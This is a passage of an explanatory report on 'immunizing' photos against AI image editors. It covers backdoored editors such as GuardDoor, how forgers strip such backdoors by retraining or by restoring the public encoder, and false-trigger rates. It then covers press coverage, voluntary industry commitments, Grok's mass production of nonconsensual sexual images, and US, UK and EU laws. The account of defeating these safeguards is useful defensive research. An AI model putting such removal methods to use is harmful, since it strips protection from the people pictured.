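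Kang and colleagues then hardened the model by repeatedly simulating a long retraining attack during training and adjusting the model so that its protection would survive. Simulating only a few steps of the attack didn't help, but simulating a full pass did. The hardened model still scored 0.622 after the real forger had made 20 passes, though it scored only 0.495 in a second run of the experiment.

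The hardening made the model worse even on unprotected images. Its reconstructions of them drifted further from the original model's, with PSNR, a measure of pixel accuracy, falling from 30.9 to 25.7 decibels, which means the squared error roughly tripled. The researchers describe the extra resistance as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security".

Even that result assumes that the forger can't get the developer's original, unmodified encoder. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, that encoder is public, and anyone could swap it back in without training anything. The defense therefore only makes sense for a model that has had the backdoor since its release.

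Open-weight models look like the weakest point of the proposal. A company that keeps its model on its own servers may not need a backdoor, since it could check each upload for the trigger and refuse the edit, much as the filters that Nasery and colleagues exploited already refuse some photos. When people run an open-weight model themselves, no company can check their photos, so the protection has to be inside the model, where users can remove it. A backdoor would still stop people who use the downloaded model unchanged. But once one person removes it, they can share the cleaned model with everyone else, including people who wouldn't have known how to remove it.

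### Other companies' editors

A forger can also use an AI editor whose developer never agreed to take part. In 2022, Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, seemed unlikely to agree. Gizmodo reported that the company was much more reluctant than OpenAI to restrict what people made with its system, and that its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, had resisted calls for more restrictions.

Even if every developer takes part, the incentive argument covers only each developer's own models, because the company that makes a perturbation can't control how its competitors train their models. *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025) describes poor transfer between models as a key challenge for immunization.

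Developers could get around this in two ways, but no one has tried either at scale. They could compute each perturbation against all their models together, as *VETO* does with two. But companies that keep their parameters secret would have to let competitors' APIs run calculations on their models, and all the models would have to share the same small pixel limit. Or each developer could plant the others' perturbations, which would only require a supply of protected photos. Kang and colleagues list support for existing protection tools among their requirements, but they tested one tool and describe the rest as an open question.

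An industry-wide trigger would be simpler, and probably the only version a platform could apply to every upload without running each photo through half a dozen services. But it would give forgers a single target. They can use any public API to produce as many before-and-after pairs as they like, and Kang and colleagues' forger needed only 73.

### Edits that nobody meant to block

An unprotected photo can also trigger a model's backdoor. In *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They trained InstructPix2Pix, an editor that follows written instructions, to return a fixed picture whenever a photo contained a hidden watermark, and compared three watermarking tools.

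With the best tool, StegaStamp, the backdoor triggered on 95.6 percent of watermarked photos and no ordinary ones. With the worst, VINE, it triggered on 55.2 percent of watermarked photos and 11.4 percent of ordinary ones. A third, RoSteALS, had a false trigger rate of 0.3 percent, at which an editor handling a million ordinary photos a day would ruin about 3,000 of them.

StegaStamp's false trigger rate rose to 8.3 percent after JPEG compression. Many photos online are JPEGs, so a developer would have to fix that before launch. The backdoor caught only 1.9 percent of watermarked photos after rotation, 19.7 percent after cropping and resizing, and 20.1 percent after blurring. Chen and colleagues may have used larger changes than a careful forger would want to make, but a forger who wants only a face can crop heavily.

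Pictures that nobody protected may also trigger GuardDoor. Its trigger is the noise that Stable Diffusion 2.1 leaves when it rebuilds a photo. Every picture the model generates passes through the same decoder, so generated pictures should contain similar noise. If so, a user who generated a picture and then wanted to change a detail would get a black rectangle, and so would anyone who tried to edit a photo a second time. Zeng and colleagues tested GuardDoor on photographs and paintings, which wouldn't reveal this problem. A developer could probably avoid it by making the trigger with an encoder and decoder that the editor never uses.

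Some legitimate edits would fail even if the trigger worked perfectly. The owner of a protected photo could no longer edit it with the same tool and would have to keep an unprotected original. If platforms protected every upload, they would also block a restorer working on a family's old pictures or a satirist working on a politician's press photo. The politician's office could also protect the photo to stop the satirist. Salman and colleagues don't say who may protect a photo from editing, and a law that compelled developers to honor the perturbations would have to specify this.

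## How the press, companies and lawmakers responded

When MIT publicized PhotoGuard in July 2023, much of the coverage presented it as a tool people could use on their own pictures. APH Networks reposted an ExtremeTech article under the headline *MIT's 'PhotoGuard' Prevents AI From Editing Your Images*. CNN's Catherine Thorbecke wrote that PhotoGuard "stops AI models from being able to manipulate the picture", which MIT News quoted in its summary of the coverage. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that the researchers could "at least protect existing images". However, PhotoGuard can't protect copies that somebody has already made of a photo.

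The researchers hoped that the companies behind the models would provide an API for protecting images. On their lab's blog, Gradient Science, they wrote that their goal was "not to suggest that individual users should safeguard their own images by themselves". ExtremeTech quoted this statement in the body of its article.

Those who didn't get past it could have been misled into relying on PhotoGuard, which the team was still advising against. They might have immunized a photo and then shared it more freely than they otherwise would, even though the protection might not work against the next model.

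Some reporters also gave the wrong impression of which editors PhotoGuard worked on. Ross Cristantiello of Boston.com wrote that it would make images resistant to models "such as DALL-E and Midjourney", and VentureBeat named the same two. Part of the confusion may have started at MIT. The MIT EECS article opened with DALL-E and Midjourney as examples of generators that make fakes easy, but it didn't claim that anyone had tested PhotoGuard on them.

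Salman and colleagues had run their experiments only on Stable Diffusion v1.5. They wrote that their methods could apply to other diffusion models. But computing a perturbation requires a model's parameters, which OpenAI and Midjourney kept secret.

Some of the coverage did report the request to developers. The MIT EECS article, which MIT News also carried, gave several paragraphs to it and quoted Salman's call for regulation. MIT Technology Review reported Mądry's view that tech companies should immunize uploads automatically. VentureBeat began by presenting PhotoGuard as a defense against DALL-E and Midjourney, and summarized the paper's argument accurately but only at the very end. There, Salman explained that a fully effective tool would need a version for each present and future model. That would take developers' cooperation, he said, and securing it "might require some policy action".

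### What companies promised in 2023

Mądry had hoped in 2022 to interest the major developers. Salman told Gizmodo that year that he could imagine companies, including those that build the generators, certifying uploaded pictures as immunized. The team was also working on a public API, which would have spared people from installing the code. But the team could not have promised that the protection would work against later models, because a university group can't plant a backdoor in a company's next model.

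OpenAI already had safeguards of another kind. In September 2022 it let users upload faces again, after adding measures that it said would keep those faces out of violent and sexual pictures. It also asked users not to upload photos of people without their consent. Software could block violent and sexual pictures at least some of the time, but the consent rule depended on users' honesty because OpenAI couldn't tell from a photo whether the person in it had agreed.

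The companies' first broad public promises about AI fakes came on 21 July 2023, within days of the PhotoGuard coverage. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a copy of the White House fact sheet, lists the seven that signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The official text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight commitments. In the fifth, which covers AI-generated pictures and sound, the companies agreed to develop "robust provenance, watermarking, or both", where provenance means a record of where a file came from.

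They also agreed to build "tools or APIs" that could determine whether their own systems had made a particular picture. Unlike the immunization APIs that Salman and colleagues had asked for, these would help only after someone had made a fake.

The commitment had large gaps even as a promise about labels. It covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, which for pictures meant DALL-E 2, so it exempted every existing editor. The watermark had to identify the service that made a picture but not the person who used it, so it would not help a victim find the forger.

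The text doesn't mention immunization. Another commitment, on research into the risks AI poses to society, includes "protecting privacy" and protecting children. A company could have counted work on immunization toward that commitment, but it wasn't obliged to do any.

Eight more companies signed in September, including Stability AI, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) set a different threshold for them, covering new models more powerful than the developer's own previous best, even if competitors had better ones. Stability AI had seemed an unlikely partner for the PhotoGuard team a year earlier, so its signature suggests it would accept some obligations. But people who download an open-weight model can remove a watermark much as they can remove a backdoor. Neither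 Midjourney nor xAI appears on either list.

Companies have clear reasons to prefer labels. A customer who edits a labeled photo gets the picture they asked for, with a hidden mark that most people will never notice, while a customer who edits an immunized photo gets a spoiled picture. Labels also don't require the photo's owner to prepare it in advance. Three years later, *Adversarial Attacks for Good* still described immunization as mostly a laboratory technique, while labeling had become a legal duty in the European Union.

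### Grok and the photos people had already posted

The harm that PhotoGuard was meant to prevent happened on a large scale in late 2025 and early 2026. Users of the social network X could alter photos of real people by sending a short text prompt to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and many asked it to undress the people pictured. The photos were ordinary ones that people had posted online, as Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that researchers had found Grok was producing thousands of nonconsensual sexualized images an hour. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more.

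xAI's first response, on 9 January 2026, was to limit image generation and editing to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make the images without stopping anyone willing to pay. Five days later, X's safety team announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in "revealing clothing such as bikinis", and that the rule applied to subscribers too. DW reported a second, narrower rule for pictures that users generate instead of edit. Grok would refuse to show real people in bikinis or underwear only in places where such pictures are illegal.

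The day after the new rules were announced, The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that people could still use Grok to undress others. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) summarized a Wired investigation that found dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website. Some of those pictures could predate the restrictions, so their presence doesn't prove that the filter was still failing. But Clubic also reported that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly.

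In theory, X was the ideal place to try what Salman and colleagues had proposed. Musk controlled both the network where people posted their photos and Grok, the editor that altered them, so he didn't need a competitor's cooperation. X could have immunized every upload with a perturbation computed for Grok.

But a company in that position has an easier option. X knows which photos each user has posted, so it could let users forbid Grok to edit them and store that choice in a database, without changing the pixels. A perturbation would add protection only once a copy had left X, for example when somebody saved the photo and uploaded it again from another account.

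xAI's rule is simpler still, since it depends on the edit requested and not on who owns the photo. Unlike immunization, it covers ten-year-old photos as well as new ones, and xAI can tighten it overnight without anybody replacing a picture. But the rule covers only edits involving revealing clothing, and it doesn't protect anyone if the forger uses another editor. If the perturbation worked, immunizing a photo would spoil a fake arrest as well as a fake nude.

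The episode is also relevant to Tramèr's statement to MIT EECS that developers have strong incentives to protect people in photos. Vergnolle argues that Grok's guardrails "were not missing by accident", and that xAI had removed them or never built them for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Citing internal documents, Vergnolle says Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. This is one critic's view of one unusually permissive company, but a system that relies on every developer's goodwill has to work with permissive developers too.

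Outside pressure changed xAI's behavior, at least officially. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores. According to Clubic, xAI's parent company, SpaceX, later estimated in its stock market listing documents that the legal risks connected with Grok exceeded €460 million. That sum could plausibly pay for a good deal of engineering, but the measures X announced were to refuse requests and remove posts.

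### What the laws require

Lawmakers and regulators have focused on sexual images. Most of their rules apply either to the platforms where fakes spread or to the companies whose software makes them.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to give people a way to report intimate images shared without consent, and to remove the images and any copies within 48 hours. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty and says it covers deepfakes, in advice that Hays Post reprinted as *FTC: Was your intimate image shared online without your consent?* (2026). The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells victims how to complain if a platform misses the deadline. The victim must first find and report the picture, and a whole school could see it in the 48 hours the platform has to remove it.

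Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, also works mainly through platforms. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to meet their deadline for curbing the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. It had been investigating X over Grok since January, and it published an update on the case in October. According to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), X could be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater.

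The European Union has rules for both groups. Its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify the risks their services create and reduce them before harm occurs. X filed three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome of the European Commission's investigation. X wrote its own risk assessments and left out the product that caused the trouble. Developers could do the same under any scheme that has them report on how well they protect people.

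The EU's newer rule comes closest to what Salman and colleagues wanted from lawmakers, because it puts a duty on developers before any fake exists. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI-generated sexual content made without the consent of the person shown, as well as child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban covers selling or using an AI system that produces lifelike pictures, video or audio of a recognizable person's intimate parts, or of the person in a sexually explicit act, unless that person has explicitly agreed. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Faisal's *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (2026), which also describes the ban's scope.

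Both general-purpose editors and dedicated "nudify" apps have to comply. Developers may not offer a system in the EU without adequate technical safeguards against such material. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. Since the same day, generators that were on the market before August 2026 have also had to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form. This requirement is roughly what the White House signatories had volunteered to do.

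| Measure | Who must act | What they must do | When it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 (voluntary) | AI companies that signed | Label AI-generated pictures and help people recognize them | After the fake exists |
| US Take It Down Act | Platforms | Remove reported intimate images and copies within 48 hours | After the fake has spread |
| Ofcom's measures, UK | Platforms | Stop illegal intimate images from spreading | After the fake exists |
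| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms | Assess and reduce the risks of their services | Before, if the assessment is honest |
| EU AI Act, nudification ban | Developers and users of AI systems | Build in safeguards against sexual fakes; not make or offer tools for them | Before the fake exists |
| EU AI Act, marking duty | Developers of generators | Mark output in machine-readable form | After the fake exists |

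None of these measures, as regulators and reporters describe them, requires anyone to immunize photos or keep later models responsive to old perturbations. The EU ban leaves some room for this approach, because a phrase like "adequate technical safeguards" doesn't prescribe a method. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). A developer could argue that honoring immunized photos should count toward compliance, but the argument would be weak if that were the developer's only safeguard, since the law protects everyone and most people's photos carry no perturbation.

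Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology in 2026, and xAI sued to block it. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt, who condemns both Grok and nudification apps, argued in July that the law was badly drafted, far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. A law requiring AI editors to refuse immunized photos could face similar, perhaps stronger, objections because it would also block satire and other lawful edits unrelated to nudity.

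Enforcement is a more immediate difficulty. The day after the EU ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026), but one day is too short to judge a law. Benton (2026) reported in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* that, on the day the ban began, the Commission also demanded that Apple, Google and Meta, which help people find such apps, explain how they keep the apps off their platforms.

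The operators of these sites are very unlikely to volunteer to run an immunization API, and a legal duty to run one would be as hard to enforce against them as the ban. A perturbation might sometimes work on their sites anyway, if they run an open-weight model that someone has computed it against. Their customers can't choose a different filter setting or persuade the site to comply, but they can try another site.

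The new laws offer much less protection against fakes that aren't sexual. Someone who edits a photo of a neighbor to show them being arrested breaks none of the rules on intimate images. In the EU, the picture should at least carry a machine-readable mark, if the forger used an editor that complies with the law and didn't remove the mark.
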